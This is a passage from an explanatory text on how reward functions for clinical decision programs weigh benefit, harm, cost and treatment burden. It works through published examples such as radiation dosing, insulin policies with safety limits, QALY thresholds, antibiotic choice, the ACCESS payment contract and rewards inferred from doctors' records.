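A product doesn't allow that kind of compensation. Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making*, describe ARCliDS, software that recommends how much radiation to give in the later part of treatment for lung or liver cancer. Its basic reward is

r = tcp × (1 − ntcp)

where tcp is the estimated chance of controlling the tumour and ntcp the estimated chance of damaging normal tissue. If the two events were independent, r would be the chance of controlling the tumour without a complication. A plan that is certain to cause damage scores zero, however well it controls the tumour.

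The product still implies an exchange rate, but the rate varies with the patient's prospects. A plan with 60% control and no risk scores 0.60, the same as a plan with 80% control and a 25% risk (0.80 × 0.75).

The software then adds bonuses for meeting goals. For lung cancer, a plan gets +2 if tcp is above 0.70 and ntcp is below 0.172. A plan that misses that goal gets +1 if tcp is above 0.50 and ntcp is below 0.50. The bonuses are large compared with the product, which can't exceed 1.

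| Plan | tcp | ntcp | Product | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower dose | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2 | 2.59 |
| Higher dose | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 1 | 1.66 |

The product alone favours the higher dose. With the bonuses, one extra percentage point of risk outweighs nine points of tumour control. It would outweigh any gain in control, since a plan with 100% tumour control and an 18% risk would score only 1.82.

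The 17.2% cut-off is a goal for a whole population, and the detailed lung data covered 67 patients, so one percentage point is less than one patient. A cliff like this might be defensible if the cut-off instead marked a real clinical boundary and the software could determine which side of it a patient was on. Niraula and colleagues also acknowledge that some patients may be unable to reach the goals. In liver cancer, the program failed to meet the intended goal (tcp above 0.90 and ntcp below 0.25), so they fell back on a cut-off of 0.50 for both.

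The reward also counts only one type of tissue damage, but doctors treating lung cancer worry about the heart as well as the lungs, and a liver tumour may lie close to the intestine. The formula records whether a complication happens, not how severe it is, so severity matters only if it is part of the designers' definition of a complication.

Niraula and colleagues report that the software improved on 74% of the lung decisions that had turned out badly, and on 30% of the liver ones. The patients never received the recommended doses, so "improved" means that the recommendation differed from the original decision in a direction that a fixed rule counts as good. For a patient whose tumour was not controlled and who also suffered tissue damage, the rule counts a lower dose as better than a higher one, so the evaluation also depends on a judgement about harm and benefit.

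### Limits on harm

Missing a threshold in a reward only costs the program a bonus. A constraint rules the option out. The simplest constraints remove particular actions, as when Maass and Kim allow the strong treatment only once. (They enforce this by sending any simulated patient who gets it twice straight to the worst possible state.)

A constrained Markov decision process applies the same idea to the results of a whole policy. It keeps benefit and harm as separate totals:

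maximise expected benefit, subject to expected harm ≤ limit

Algorithms often solve this with a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price:

L = expected benefit − λ × (expected harm − limit)

The program finds the best policy for the current λ, the weight on harm. It then raises λ if that policy exceeds the harm limit and lowers λ if the policy stays under it. For any fixed λ, the objective is a weighted sum of benefit and harm, but the designer sets the harm limit instead of choosing the weight directly.

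Suppose there are three ways of dosing insulin:

| Policy | Benefit | Severe lows per 100 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 10 | 6 |
| Moderate | 8 | 3 |
| Cautious | 5 | 1 |

With a limit of 3, the moderate policy is best, and any λ between 0.67 and 1.5 would also select it. With a limit of 2, the moderate policy exceeds the limit and the cautious one leaves part of the allowance unused. The best solution is to assign half the patients to each policy at random, for an average benefit of 6.5 and an average of 2 severe lows. This is mathematically correct, but it would be hard to explain to a patient who was assigned the worse policy. It also shows that a limit on average harm doesn't control which patients are harmed.

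### A limit with a confidence test

Expected harm is itself an estimate, and a policy that looks safe in a few months of records may not be. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, propose "Seldonian" algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Their condition for a new treatment policy is

Pr(harm under the new policy ≤ harm under the old one) ≥ 1 − δ

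The probability is over the datasets the algorithm might have received. With δ = 0.05, at most one in twenty of those datasets should lead it to adopt a more harmful policy.

They tested the idea on insulin before meals, using a standard formula:

dose = (glucose − target) / CF + (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR

A doctor has to tune CF and CR for each person. In the experiment, the doctor first gives a range for each, and every day of data uses a pair of values drawn at random from those ranges. The algorithm then considers 27 narrower ranges. With glucose g in mmol/L, it scores them on two rewards:

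main reward = −(g − 6)²/5 below 6, and −(g − 6)²/10 from 6 upwards

harm reward = −(g − 6)²/5 below 6, and 0 from 6 upwards

For each candidate range, the algorithm reweights the past days to estimate what would have happened under that range. A candidate passes only if a pessimistic estimate of its harm reward is at least as good as an optimistic estimate for the doctor's original range. Because all 28 estimates must hold at once, each uses an error rate of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The algorithm picks the passing candidate with the best main reward. If none passes, it returns "No Solution Found" and the doctor's range stays in place.

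In 200 trials on one virtual patient, this method never increased low glucose. The same algorithm without the safety test often did, even though its reward also penalised low glucose. With about 180 days of data, the version with the test almost always found a new policy.

The comparison slightly overstates the safe version's advantage, because after roughly 75 days of data the ordinary algorithm also avoided increasing lows at least 95% of the time. The safe version began to return policies frequently only at 100 to 150 days. So in this experiment the test mainly protected the patient from changes based on too little data, but it also meant waiting an extra month or two. The test is still useful, since someone using the ordinary algorithm wouldn't know when the dangerous period was over.

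The guarantee also covers only the harm that the designer wrote down. In this harm reward, a healthy reading of 90 mg/dL gets a penalty of 0.20 and a dangerous reading of 40 gets a penalty of 2.86, so fourteen readings of 90 count about as much as one of 40. A new policy could therefore cause more dangerous lows and still pass if it also raised enough readings from 90 to 108. Thomas and colleagues mention a cruder measure that avoids this problem by assigning −1 to any day with an unacceptable event and 0 to any other day.

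### Do limits only move the problem?

Using constraints arguably just replaces an argument about weights with an argument about limits. In the insulin example, a limit of 3 and a λ of 1 lead to the same policy, and neither number comes from the data.

But limits are easier to argue about than weights. A diabetes doctor can say whether three severe lows per 100 patients a year is acceptable, and can compare that with published rates. Hardly anyone could say whether λ should be 0.6 or 0.7, although the policy changes between them. Thomas and colleagues give a non-medical example of how hard such a weight is to guess. They predicted the university grades of 43,303 students and penalised any gap between the average errors for men and women. A penalty weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26 grade points and a weight of 1 cut it to 0.04, which a user couldn't have predicted from the weights.

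The insulin method uses current care as the limit, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. This works well if current care is decent. If a patient already has frequent episodes of low blood sugar, a limit of "no worse than now" gives little protection, and the designer needs to set an absolute limit, which the method also allows.

Limits have a drawback too, because a program gets no reward for staying well below one. It will accept harm right up to the limit for a tiny gain in benefit. Thomas and colleagues saw this in a simpler test on synthetic data, where the gap between two groups settled just under the permitted maximum as the amount of data grew. Their remedy was to keep a penalty as well as the limit. That seems the better design for medicine too, because the limit guards against a badly chosen weight and the penalty still gives the program a reason to reduce harm further.

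### Leaving the weights open

Patients disagree about how much side effects matter, so even a carefully chosen weight for them in the reward function will be wrong for many patients. Yu and colleagues describe CATIE, a large 18-month American trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Its first results, in 2005, showed that patients stayed on olanzapine longer than on the other drugs but also gained more weight on it. Patients differ on whether fewer symptoms are worth the weight gain.

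Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, used these data to build a decision aid covering symptoms, weight gain and quality of life. They don't ask for the patient's weights and then compute a treatment. They compute the best treatment for every possible set of weights and report which preferences would make each treatment the right choice. With two goals, the reward is

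reward = (1 − δ) × (first goal) + δ × (second goal)

This δ is a preference weight and is unrelated to the error rate above. One of their illustrations has four treatments, and the goals could be symptom relief and freedom from side effects.

| Treatment | First goal | Second goal | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
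| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

Patients can use this table without choosing an exact δ. Someone who cares somewhat more about side effects than symptoms can see that treatment 2 suits a wide range of such preferences. Someone whose δ is close to 0.43 can see that treatments 1 and 2 are about equally good and might choose the cheaper one. A poster by the same researchers, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, phrases such a result as advice to take one treatment "if you would trade up to 7 points of symptom reduction" for one point of better functioning.

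The method assumes that the patient's weights stay the same over a series of decisions. Lizotte and Laber (2016) object in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* that living with a side effect may change how much a patient minds it.

They also show that weighted sums can rule out sensible compromises. Suppose three treatments score (1, 9), (9, 1) and (4.9, 4.9) on two goals. With equal weights, the two extreme treatments each score 5 and the moderate one scores 4.9. With any other weights, one of the extremes scores even higher. So no weighted sum ever recommends the moderate treatment, though many patients might want it. Multiplying the two scores would favor it, since 4.9 × 4.9 is about 24 and 1 × 9 is 9. So would adding their square roots, which gives 4.43 for the moderate treatment and 4 for each extreme.

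A Pareto set doesn't require picking a formula. It excludes a treatment only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Here it contains the first three treatments but not (4.6, 4.6). Lizotte and Laber think this may still be too strict, because (4.6, 4.6) is almost as good as the third treatment, which a patient might be allergic to. They propose a looser test that ignores differences too small to matter in practice.

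### Returning more than one treatment

*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) bases its method on the smallest difference in each outcome that would make clinicians change a patient's treatment if everything else were equal. Clinicians state these differences without having to compare one outcome with another. The program recommends a single treatment if it is better than the alternative by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise, it returns both treatments with the expected results of each, and the clinician and patient choose.

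One of their examples uses a trial that compared the drug nefazodone alone with nefazodone plus cognitive behavioural therapy in 681 people with chronic depression. The outcomes are depression and physical functioning. Suppose that differences of 3 points on the depression scale and 5 points on the physical functioning scale are large enough to matter. If adding therapy improves depression by 4 points and worsens physical functioning by 2, the rule recommends the combination. If physical functioning worsens by 6 instead, the rule returns both options.

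Laber and colleagues also simulated patients with different preferences. When many patients faced a real conflict between outcomes, a weighted sum with slightly wrong weights could do almost as badly as a doctor who always picked the worse treatment from the returned set. A doctor who picked the better treatment three times out of four got fairly steady results whatever the patient's preference.

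That is a good argument against a single composite score, but the figure of three in four is an assumption. The method also helps least when the choice is hardest. In the simulation with the most conflict, only 10% of patients had a single best treatment, so the rule left the choice open for the other 90%. To get a firmer answer for each patient, researchers have tried estimating individual preferences, as in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023).

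Weighing harms against benefits is also harder across a series of decisions, because the best first treatment depends on what the doctor will choose later. Laber and colleagues keep a first treatment on the recommended list if it would be a reasonable choice under at least one rule for choosing later treatments that is consistent with the recommendations. This preserves choice but can make the list longer.

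### Rare, severe harm and common, mild harm

These methods can give very different results when one treatment has a rare, severe harm and another has a common, mild one. Suppose two drugs work equally well. Drug A causes fatal liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000 and has no other side effects. Drug B causes mild nausea in half of patients.

| Method | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A if a death counts for less than 500 times a case of nausea, otherwise B |
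| Product, counting every harm equally | A, with a 99.9% chance of no harm against 50% |
| Limit of 1 death in 2,000 | B |
| Limit of 1 death in 500 | A |
| Pareto set | Both |
| Set-valued rule, if one percentage point of survival is the smallest difference that matters | A |

Most people would probably refuse to risk death to avoid mild nausea, but only some of these methods reliably reflect that preference. The product does badly because it ignores severity. The set-valued rule fails less obviously, because a threshold that sounds reasonable for survival in advanced cancer is far too coarse for a drug that kills one patient in a thousand. The weighted sum reflects the preference if the weight on death is large enough. But many published rewards use small round weights, and penalties of 100 for death and 1 for nausea fall well short of a ratio of 500 to 1.

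All of this assumes that the death rate is known. In records of 500 patients on drug A, there is about a 61% chance that nobody died of liver failure. If nobody did, the drug looks harmless however heavily death is weighted, because the weight is multiplied by an estimated death rate of zero.

The confidence test in the insulin experiment wouldn't help here. It uses Student's t-test, which estimates uncertainty from the variation in the data. If the records contain no deaths, there is no variation, so the test gives a death rate of zero with no uncertainty. An exact calculation would require about 6,000 patients without a single death to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. Thomas and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded measure of harm but would require about six million patients for the same limit.

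## How do money, scarce drugs and treatment burden enter the reward?

The two-drug formula in the first section subtracted 0.1 × cost, with no payer specified. Hospitals, insurers, patients and families each pay for different parts of the same treatment, so a designer has to decide whose costs to count.

Suppose a patient has nearly recovered and would do equally well with one more day in hospital or with a visiting nurse at home. The insurer pays the hospital a fixed sum for the whole admission and pays for home nursing separately.

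| Who pays | One more day in hospital | Home today |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 800 | 100 |
| Insurer | 0 | 300 |
| Patient and family | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 800 | 1,000 |

Counting only the hospital's costs favours sending the patient home, by 700. Counting only the insurer's costs favours the extra day by 300, and counting everyone's favours it by 200. The family's 600 is mostly a relative's lost pay, which hospital records don't contain, so a program trained on those records will leave it out unless someone adds it. (Designers also use cost as a stand-in for health or need, which causes separate problems that a later section covers.)

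### Health and money on one scale

In quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the measure mentioned in the first section, a year in full health counts as 1, a year at a quality weight of 0.6 counts as 0.6, and death counts as 0. The weights mostly come from surveys that ask people, for example, how much life they would give up to avoid a health problem. To compare QALYs with money, economists use a threshold, which is the most a health system will pay for one QALY:

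net monetary benefit = threshold × QALYs gained − added cost

A treatment that adds 0.05 QALYs and costs 1,000 has a net benefit of +500 at a threshold of 30,000 per QALY and −250 at 15,000. It breaks even at 20,000.

A reward function can apply the same calculation monthly, with each month's reward equal to threshold × quality weight / 12, minus that month's costs. At a threshold of 30,000 and a quality weight of 0.8, the monthly reward is 2,000 before costs. Death needs no separate penalty because the months after it add no reward.

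QALYs offer a less arbitrary way to choose between the two drugs at the end of the previous section. In the weighted sum, drug B, which commonly caused mild nausea, scored better than drug A, which carried a rare, fatal harm, only if a death counted for more than 500 cases of nausea. If the nausea lasts a month and lowers the quality weight by 0.1, the patient loses about 0.0083 QALYs. A patient who would otherwise live ten years at a weight of 0.8 loses 8 QALYs by dying. That is 960 times as much, so drug B scores better.

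The threshold is a political choice. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, now uses £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY when it appraises new medicines. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, and *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, linked the rise to trade negotiations. If the treatment above costs £1,000, it only breaks even at £20,000 per QALY, but at £25,000 it is worth £250 more than it costs. For very rare diseases NICE goes up to £300,000 per QALY, which would make the same gain worth £14,000 more than the treatment costs.

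The new threshold range doesn't yet apply to NICE's clinical guidelines, though NICE has proposed extending it and is waiting for the government to decide. A designer who wants a treatment-planning program to follow national policy therefore has two thresholds to choose from, and would have to retrain the program if the policy changed.

In *Optimizing the simultaneous management of blood pressure and cholesterol for type 2 diabetes patients*, Mason, Denton and colleagues (2014) built a Markov decision process to work out when patients should start each drug. They compared its plans with published guidelines and traced the trade-off between QALYs and treatment costs. Showing the whole trade-off lets readers apply any threshold, much as the schizophrenia decision aid let patients apply their own weights.

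### The burden of taking treatment

QALYs can also include treatment burden. Suppose taking a daily pill lowers a person's quality weight by 0.003, which amounts to about one day of healthy life a year. If the pill prevents one stroke a year per 1,000 patients, and each stroke would have taken away 5 QALYs, the average patient gains 0.005 QALYs a year. Subtracting the burden leaves a net gain of 0.002, so the pill is worth taking. A second pill with the same burden that prevents half as many strokes gains only 0.0025, so prescribing it would lower the reward.

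At a threshold of £30,000, the inconvenience of one pill counts as £90 a year, which is more than many old blood pressure drugs cost. Patients differ greatly in how much they mind taking pills, so someone who hardly notices should have both, while someone who loses 0.01 by taking one should have neither. Messages from a program can also be a burden, so the reward in Oralytics, a tooth-brushing trial covered later, includes a penalty for prompts.

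### The disability objection

Extending a disabled person's life counts for less when benefits are measured in QALYs. In the nausea example, a second patient might also have ten more years to live, but with a disability that gives those years a quality weight of 0.4. That patient's death would lose 4 QALYs, equivalent to 480 cases of nausea, which is below the cut-off of 500. Because the patient is disabled, the formula recommends drug A, which kills 1 patient in 1,000.

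American law restricts this use of QALYs. A section of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research*, bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage, payment or incentives. It puts a similar ban on the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments. It also protects patients' freedom to choose a treatment based on how they weigh a longer life against the risk of disability.

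A 2024 federal rule applies more widely, because it covers organisations that receive federal health funding. It bars them from denying or limiting care using a measure that values extending life less on the basis of disability. The rule doesn't ban QALYs in academic research, or every use of them in care. In September 2026 a court struck down the rule's provisions on community living, but DREDF, a disability rights organisation, reports that the order did not affect the other parts. An American hospital that wanted to use a QALY-based reward to choose treatments would probably need legal advice first.

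Defenders of the QALY reply that it often helps disabled people. If only years of life count, a drug that restores the use of a hand without lengthening life scores zero. This is a good argument for measuring quality, but it doesn't justify valuing disabled people's added years less. A designer can separate the two by counting each added year as 1 for everybody and applying quality weights only to changes in quality. Either patient's death then counts as a loss of 10 QALYs, and both get drug B. But an extra year in severe pain also counts as much as an extra year in comfort.

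Committees such as NICE's may treat the QALY as one consideration among several, but a program that maximises a QALY reward has no committee to overrule it.

The weights also depend on who rates the health states. People living with a disability often rate their lives higher than the general public would. Using their ratings would narrow the gap between the value assigned to extending their lives and the value assigned to extending the lives of people without the disability. But it would also shrink the measured benefit of treating the disability, since a patient whose health is rated 0.8 has less to gain than one rated 0.4.

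### Antibiotics and costs to other patients

Some costs fall on people who aren't receiving the treatment at all. Broad-spectrum antibiotics are more likely to cure an infection, but heavy use breeds resistant bacteria that make later infections harder to treat. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, put this trade-off into a reward for treating urinary tract infections:

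reward = ω × (1 if the drug works, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × (1 if the drug is first-line, otherwise 0)

First-line drugs are the narrower drugs that doctors should try first, and second-line drugs are the broad ones. If a broad drug has a 95% chance of working and a narrow one has an 85% chance, the broad drug scores 0.95ω and the narrow one scores 0.85ω + (1 − ω). The broad drug therefore scores higher only if ω is above about 0.91.

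An ω of 0.5 strongly favors narrow drugs, though it looks like an even balance. At that value, the program will choose a broad drug only if it is 100 percentage points more likely to work. The required advantage falls to about 18 points at 0.85 and about 9 at 0.92. Boominathan and colleagues searched only between 0.85 and 1, where nearly all the interesting choices lie.

The data came from 13,682 women treated at two Boston hospitals. Laboratories had tested each infection against all four drugs in the study, so the researchers knew which drugs would have worked, including those the doctor didn't prescribe. Most studies of treatment policies have to estimate how the alternatives would have worked. The doctors had to prescribe without the test results, because these take days to arrive and treatment has to start at once.

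The table compares policies on 3,941 later infections. The second row follows from the share of infections that resisted nitrofurantoin, a first-line drug.

| Policy | Ineffective treatment | Second-line drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |
| Learned, few second-line drugs | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Learned, more second-line drugs | 9.0% | 28.2% |

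Boominathan and colleagues emphasise that their policies beat the doctors on both measures. Giving everyone nitrofurantoin would also have beaten the doctors on both, without any machine learning, and the learned policy that prescribes few second-line drugs improves on that by only 0.2 percentage points. The doctors may have had reasons for their prescriptions that the reward doesn't include. For example, nitrofurantoin is a poor choice for patients with weak kidneys, and some patients are allergic to particular drugs.

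The result in the last row is more impressive, but it depends on the weight ω. Per 1,000 patients, that policy prevents 20 more ineffective treatments than giving everyone nitrofurantoin, but it uses 282 more second-line prescriptions, or about 14 for each ineffective treatment prevented. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much future resistance those prescriptions cause. The study doesn't estimate that, so whoever sets ω has to judge it. The penalty also covers the side effects of second-line drugs, which might deserve a separate term because they affect the patient being treated.

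Boominathan and colleagues also tested a reward that accounts for the burden of alerts on doctors. Doctors ignore computer alerts when there are too many, so this version gave the program a small bonus for leaving a case to the doctor. When the program left 45% of cases to doctors, ineffective treatment fell by 2.0 percentage points among the cases it decided. When it left 85%, the fall was 3.1 points, because it had kept the cases where doctors did worst. Averaged over all patients, though, the fall was about 1.1 points when it left 45% of cases and 0.5 when it left 85%. A larger bonus therefore makes each alert more useful but leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

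A drug in short supply calls for a similar penalty, since a dose given to one patient is unavailable to another. Suppose five patients would gain 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 QALYs from a drug and the hospital has three doses. If the reward subtracts a penalty between 0.10 and 0.20 QALYs for each dose, the program will give the drug to the three patients who would gain most. When a new shipment brings enough for everyone, the penalty should drop to zero. Otherwise, the program will keep withholding the drug from patients who would benefit.

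### Time to control

Chronic disease adds the cost of months of appointments, phone calls and changes of medication. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, propose a reward for bringing conditions such as high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes under control quickly. In their diabetes simulation, it pays for three milestones based on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months:

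| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| HbA1c first falls by 1 percentage point | +1.0 |
| HbA1c first falls by 1.5 points | +1.5 |
| HbA1c first stays below 7% for four weeks | +2.5 |
| Each change of medication | −0.01 |
| Each week with an operational action, such as a call to the patient | −0.005 |

The penalties are tiny. A call every week for a year subtracts 0.26, about a quarter of the reward for the smallest milestone, and it would take 250 medication changes to cancel the reward for control. The medication penalty applies to changing a drug, not to taking it, so a patient can stay on the strongest treatment for years without penalty, while stopping an unnecessary drug incurs one. The reward doesn't include the drug's price or side effects.

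The speed of disease control affects the reward only through the discount factor, which is 0.97 a week. Control after 12 weeks is worth about 1.73, and control after a year about 0.51. Health economists discount far less. At NICE's usual rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit a year away keeps about 97% of its value, compared with 21% here.

The milestones can also reward overtreatment. A patient who starts at 7.4% and settles at 6.9% is under control and earns a reward of 2.5. Lowering the same patient to 5.9% earns another 2.5 for the two falls from baseline, even though intensive treatment increases the risk of dangerously low glucose. Each milestone also counts only once, so the full reward remains if the patient later loses control.

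Singh and colleagues tested the reward on simulated patients. Some versions of the program gave more weight to records from clinicians whose patients had done well. They also tried a simpler reward that looked only at whether the patient was controlled or doing badly at the end, with the same charges. These are the results for diabetes:

| Policy | Reached first milestone | Reached control |
|---|---|---|
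| Simulated clinicians | 91% | 27% |
| Milestone reward, all records equal | 72% | 16% |
| Milestone reward, better clinicians weighted more | 74% | 17% |
| End-only reward, better clinicians weighted more | 92% | 42% |

The policy trained with the milestone reward did worse than the clinicians it learned from. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of reward mattered more than weighting the clinicians, although they conclude the opposite. With the milestone reward, the weighting raised control by one percentage point, while changing the reward raised it by 25. They didn't test the end-only reward with all records weighted equally, so the table can't show whether the weighting helped there.

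They suggest that more frequent feedback didn't help because the milestone reward gave too much credit for partial improvement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the program also reached the first milestone less often. Part of the problem may be that the state, as they describe it, doesn't record whether the program has already collected the reward for control. The program then can't distinguish between two patients who have the same readings but different rewards still available.

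### When a payment contract sets the reward

Singh and colleagues defend their milestones by pointing to ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme that began in July 2026. They argue that a reward based on its targets "inherits its validity" from the agency that runs Medicare. ACCESS pays digital health companies according to patients' outcomes (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*) and will expand to chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and quitting tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

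Singh and colleagues' reward follows the payment contract only loosely. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets two targets for most measures, control and minimum improvement, and meeting either is enough. For blood pressure, a patient succeeds by finishing below 130 or by improving by 15 points. The contract pays nothing extra for reaching both targets or for reaching either one sooner, whereas the reward gives credit for both and discounts heavily for delay. Singh and colleagues say that the contract supports roughly equal weights for first improvement and control, but their simulation used 1.0 for first improvement and 2.5 for control.

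A company could instead use the payment itself as the reward. For a patient with diabetes or another condition in the same track, the first year pays up to $420, of which Medicare provides $336. Medicare withholds half of its share until the end of the year. The company gets the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet every target that applies to them. According to the actuarial firm Milliman, payment below that level falls in proportion, but never to less than half. Ignoring a separate deduction for duplicated services, 100 patients would bring in:

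| Patients who meet every target | Medicare payment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | $16,800 |
| 30 | $20,160 |
| 40 | $26,880 |
| 50 to 100 | $33,600 |

Each success between the 25th and the 50th is worth $672, and every other success is worth nothing. A program maximising this payment would concentrate on the patients closest to their targets and stop once it was confident of reaching 50. The payment also doesn't rise for sicker patients, who usually take more work, as McDermott+ notes in *Assessing ACCESS*.

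Small differences around the targets also matter too much. A patient whose systolic pressure falls from 131 to 129 counts as a success, while one whose pressure falls from 160 to 146 doesn't, though the second has almost certainly gained more. Patients have to meet every target, so one with a body mass index of 35 whose blood pressure falls by 40 points but who loses only 4% of their weight counts as a failure. In this track, companies can submit final readings up to 90 days before the end of the year, and a success still counts if the patient gets worse afterwards.

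Under the contract, Medicare also pays for drugs, scans and laboratory tests separately from the company's payment. An expensive weight-loss drug therefore lets the company meet several targets at once at no cost to itself, while Medicare and the patient share the bill. A program trained to maximize the company's payment would gain nothing by trying a cheaper drug first.

CMS has anticipated some of these problems. It measures improvement from each patient's starting point so that companies have less reason to avoid the sickest, and it plans to publish risk-adjusted results. The 50% requirement lasts through 2027, but CMS's *How does the ACCESS payment approach differ from traditional Medicare fee-for-service?* describes a threshold that rises with each year of participation. Doctors working under the contract also have professional duties that limit how far they will go in pursuit of payment,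 a limit that a program trained only on the payment formula lacks. The first full years of care end in July 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how companies will respond.

The 50% rule is a reasonable way to share financial risk between Medicare and a company, but a bad guide to treating any one patient. A designer could keep the contract's clinical measures, replace the rule with credit for each point of improvement down to a safe level, and subtract drug costs at the price Medicare pays. The patient who went from 160 to 146 would then get more credit than the one who went from 131 to 129.

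## How can the judgement of clinicians and patients set the reward?

Researchers chose most of the weights described so far, often without much evidence. A designer can instead try to infer weights from the treatments doctors gave, from judgements about which of two patients fared better, or from patients' answers about what matters to them.

### Inferring the reward from doctors' choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain the choices people made, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best policy under a given reward. For example, if doctors often tolerate slightly low blood pressure to avoid giving more fluid, they presumably think extra fluid does harm.

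*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* applied this method to intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Every ten minutes, the program chose whether the patient should be on a ventilator and which of four levels of propofol, a sedative, to give. The researchers wrote seven reward terms, and the program inferred their weights.

The method assumes that doctors tend to choose better treatments but don't always choose the best one:

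chance of choosing a = exp(α × value of a) / (sum of exp(α × value) over all actions)

The value of an action is the expected return after taking it, and α sets how reliably doctors pick the better option. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, a doctor picks the better one 73% of the time when α is 1 and 95% of the time when α is 3. The program tries a set of weights, works out the value of each action under them, and calculates how likely the doctors' recorded choices would be. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats, mostly keeping changes that make the records more likely. It settled on these weights:

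| Reward term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate, heart rate and blood acidity in the normal range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in those measurements | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it when oxygen criteria aren't met | 0.08 |
| Staying on it | 0.28 |
| Penalty for going back on it | 0.02 |

The researchers concluded from the inferred weights that doctors care most about stable vital signs and the cost of extra time on the ventilator. But quite different weights fit the records almost as well. The inferred weights matched 53.9% of the doctors' decisions in the test records, and equal weights on all seven terms matched 53.5%. Nearly all the mismatches involved sedation. Both sets of weights matched over 99% of the ventilator decisions, but this is easy to achieve because a ventilator rarely goes on or off in any given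 ten minutes.

The largest weight may also mean the opposite of what the researchers thought. They describe time on the ventilator as a cost, but their printed formula adds that term instead of subtracting it. The results suggest that the program used the formula as printed. The two sets of weights that matched the doctors well gave staying on the ventilator at least as much weight as staying off it. Three random sets gave it less weight and matched under half of the ventilator decisions. If the program did use the printed formula, the inferred reward adds 0.28 for every ten minutes a policy keeps a patient on the ventilator.

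Better data wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because many different rewards lead to the same choices. In the two-drug example from the first section, the strong drug scored higher whenever the weight on side effects was below 0.9. A doctor who always prescribes it might use a weight of 0.8, or might not care about side effects at all. The shaping theorem implies that even perfect records of perfect doctors would fit infinitely many rewards, since adding any potential-based shaping term to a reward doesn't change the best policy.

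### When choices don't reveal goals

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs doctors' choices to be close to optimal given the information in the records. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple case where this fails. Suppose treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors always choose correctly, but the records leave out blood pressure. The doctors then appear to choose A 25% of the time and B 75% for identical patients.

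With α set to 1, the formula above fits this pattern by giving B a reward about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than A's for every patient. The doctors' correct choices of A then look like mistakes, and a program that maximises this reward will give B to everyone, including the quarter of patients who need A.

Benac and colleagues tried to measure how much information might be missing. They first fitted one reward for all patients, then found the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the doctors' choices look optimal. They tested this method on records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care, where doctors could give fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither. The shared reward matched 63% of decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%.

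The 89% doesn't show that hidden information explains most of the mismatches. Each patient's adjustment has up to 120 coefficients fitted to that patient's own treatment, and the method reached 90% even when time was the only recorded variable. The size of the adjustments is more informative because it fell when useful information was added, from 13.7 with time alone to 5.6 with all 14 clinical variables. But the method assumes that doctors' decisions are near-optimal, so it can't be used to distinguish decisions made for unrecorded reasons from bad habits.

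Local rules cause a similar problem. If a unit removes breathing tubes only during the day, when more staff are available, a program that isn't given this rule could infer that doctors see little harm in an extra night on a ventilator. In the ventilation study, the reward terms came from guidelines at a hospital in Philadelphia, but the doctors whose choices set the weights worked in Boston. The researchers' first algorithm did not converge, which they blamed partly on bed shortages and doctors' personal preferences.

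Clinicians also disagree with each other. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method to find situations in which clinicians treat similar patients very differently. A single inferred reward averages over these disagreements.

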